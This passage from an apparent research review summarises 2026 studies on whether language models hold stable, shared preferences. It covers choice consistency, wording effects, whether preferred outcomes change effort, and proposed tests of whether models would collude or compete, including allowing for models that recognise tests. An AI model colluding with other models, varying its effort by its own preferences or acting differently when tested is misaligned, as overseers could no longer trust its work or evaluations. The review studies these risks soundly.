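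The pass rate averaged 59.5 per cent across 16 model configurations. But when asked to compare two versions directly, the models chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time, so they could recognise the intended order.

This test is strict, because one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge this and also report gentler measures. A curve that never falls fits the choice rates well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.93, and knowing the version helps to predict choices the researchers had set aside. The models' preferences are mostly in the right direction, with frequent local reversals. The test is also lenient in one respect, because a model that always rejects an outcome passes however much the outcome improves. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest pass rate, 80.1 per cent, but its average choice rates hardly change from one version to the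 next.

The results don't support the claim that coherence grows with scale. The small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 passed 25, 54 and 41 per cent of the time without reasoning, and 58, 74 and 59 per cent with it. The researchers add that companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

Local reversals would barely change a correlation over 500 very different outcomes, but they matter more for predicting close decisions, where two models with similar utilities might still choose differently.

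Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, examined whether different kinds of question lead to the same utilities. They gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked how much that person would pay for each option, and what price change would make the person indifferent between two options. If the person would pay \$300 for one hotel room and \$250 for another, and both have the same listed price, the price change should be \$50.

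For every model, no single set of utilities reproduced all its answers. The typical error of the best fit was between 2 and 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, but between 19 and 45 per cent for hotels. In 2 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the two methods clearly favoured different options. These results show that a utility function fitted to one kind of question may fail on another. They aren't direct evidence about a model's own goals, because the judgements concern someone else's preferences.

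Models' choices also depend on wording. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) asked models to choose between products after cues that presented the purchase as either pleasurable or practical. Every model chose the premium product more often after the pleasurable cues, on average more than twice as often. Because all the models shifted in the same direction, two of them could agree under each set of cues even if neither had a stable preference. A high correlation between two models' choices under one wording may therefore reflect similar reactions to that wording.

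### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models, using outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities or adopting certain policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting.

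The researchers then gave the same models four writing tasks, including essays and translations. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models, which did not see the promised outcome, judged which piece was better.

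| Prompts compared | How often the first produced the better work |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome and dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort and no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer and "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome and no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95 per cent interval for the first row runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any average effect is small. The second row shows that the models could write better essays and that the judges noticed when they did. Larger differences in utility did not increase the effect, and neither did letting the models reason before writing. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model.

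A model might disregard the incentive because it doesn't believe that any sponsor exists. The models did respond to harmful outcomes, which weakens this explanation, although training against helping with harm could produce the same response. Alternatively, training may have taught the models to match their effort to what the user asks for. Such a model could have preferences about the world but act on them only in other ways. Zhou and Ackerman accept that preferences may guide behaviour in settings they did not test. They cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

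*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used games instead. It fitted each model's preferences to its answers in an elicitation task, then predicted its choices in the final round of several games. Nothing follows the final round, so differences in planning or patience can't explain an error. The predictions still differed from the choices, most consistently on the model's own monetary payoff. That is a problem for anyone trying to forecast whether two models will compete.

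### Observations that would separate the explanations

Two language models could give similar answers to a values questionnaire because they share terminal goals, because their unrelated goals favour the same means, or because they share habits of answering. All three explanations predict agreement, so more questionnaires of the same kind will not distinguish them.

One useful test compares how similar models are to each other with how stable each model is across settings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences between countries depend on the deployment setting. It also repeated the fitting procedure of *Utility Engineering* in five such settings, with 50 outcomes and 122,500 choices per model. With data like these, an analyst can correlate two models' utilities within one setting and one model's utilities across two settings. If the models share stable goals, both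 correlations should be high. If only the correlation between models is high, the models share reactions to the setting.

A second test would use models whose preferences are known to differ. Mazeika and colleagues developed a method for retraining a model so that its utilities match a target, which in their study was a simulated citizens' assembly. Researchers could use this method to give two copies of one model opposite preferences over some outcomes, then repeat the whole comparison. The measured similarity over those outcomes should fall. If the copies also act differently in tasks that look nothing like the questionnaire, elicited preferences can guide behaviour. If only their answers change, the questionnaire mainly measures how the models respond to its questions.

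A test meant to forecast conflict or collusion should offer options that name the parties. For example, one model could decide whether it or the other model controls a budget. The choice should have real consequences within the task, and researchers should vary whether anyone would learn of it. They would also have to allow for models that recognise the test.

### The strongest claim that each study supports

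None of these studies narrows the correlation between two models' terminal goals to a useful interval. Each supports a more limited claim.

| Study | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | More capable models make more similar forced choices between written outcomes. |
| Seror | Seven of 39 models answer moral questions more consistently than chance, and one utility function can sometimes explain samples from several of them. |
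| Huang and colleagues | On one set of scenarios, ten models choose advice expressing each of ten values at nearly the same rates. |
| Zhang and colleagues | Most models' survey answers lie further from every country's than any two countries' answers lie from each other, and they vary by family and version. |
| *The One-Word Census* | Models often give the same answer even when many others are equally valid. |
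| *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* | Models pick the same sentences more often than position and length explain, and newer models do so more. |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Models' choices usually follow improvements in an outcome, but with many local reversals. |
| Ford and colleagues | Models' estimates of a person's preferences depend on the kind of question. |
| *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* | Cues in the wording shift all the tested models' choices in the same direction. |
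| *LLMs Contain Multitudes* | Models' preferences between countries depend on the deployment setting. |
| Zhou and Ackerman | In four writing tasks, promising seven models an outcome they prefer has little or no effect on the quality of their work. |
| *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* | Preferences fitted to elicitation answers can mispredict choices in games, especially about the model's own payoff. |
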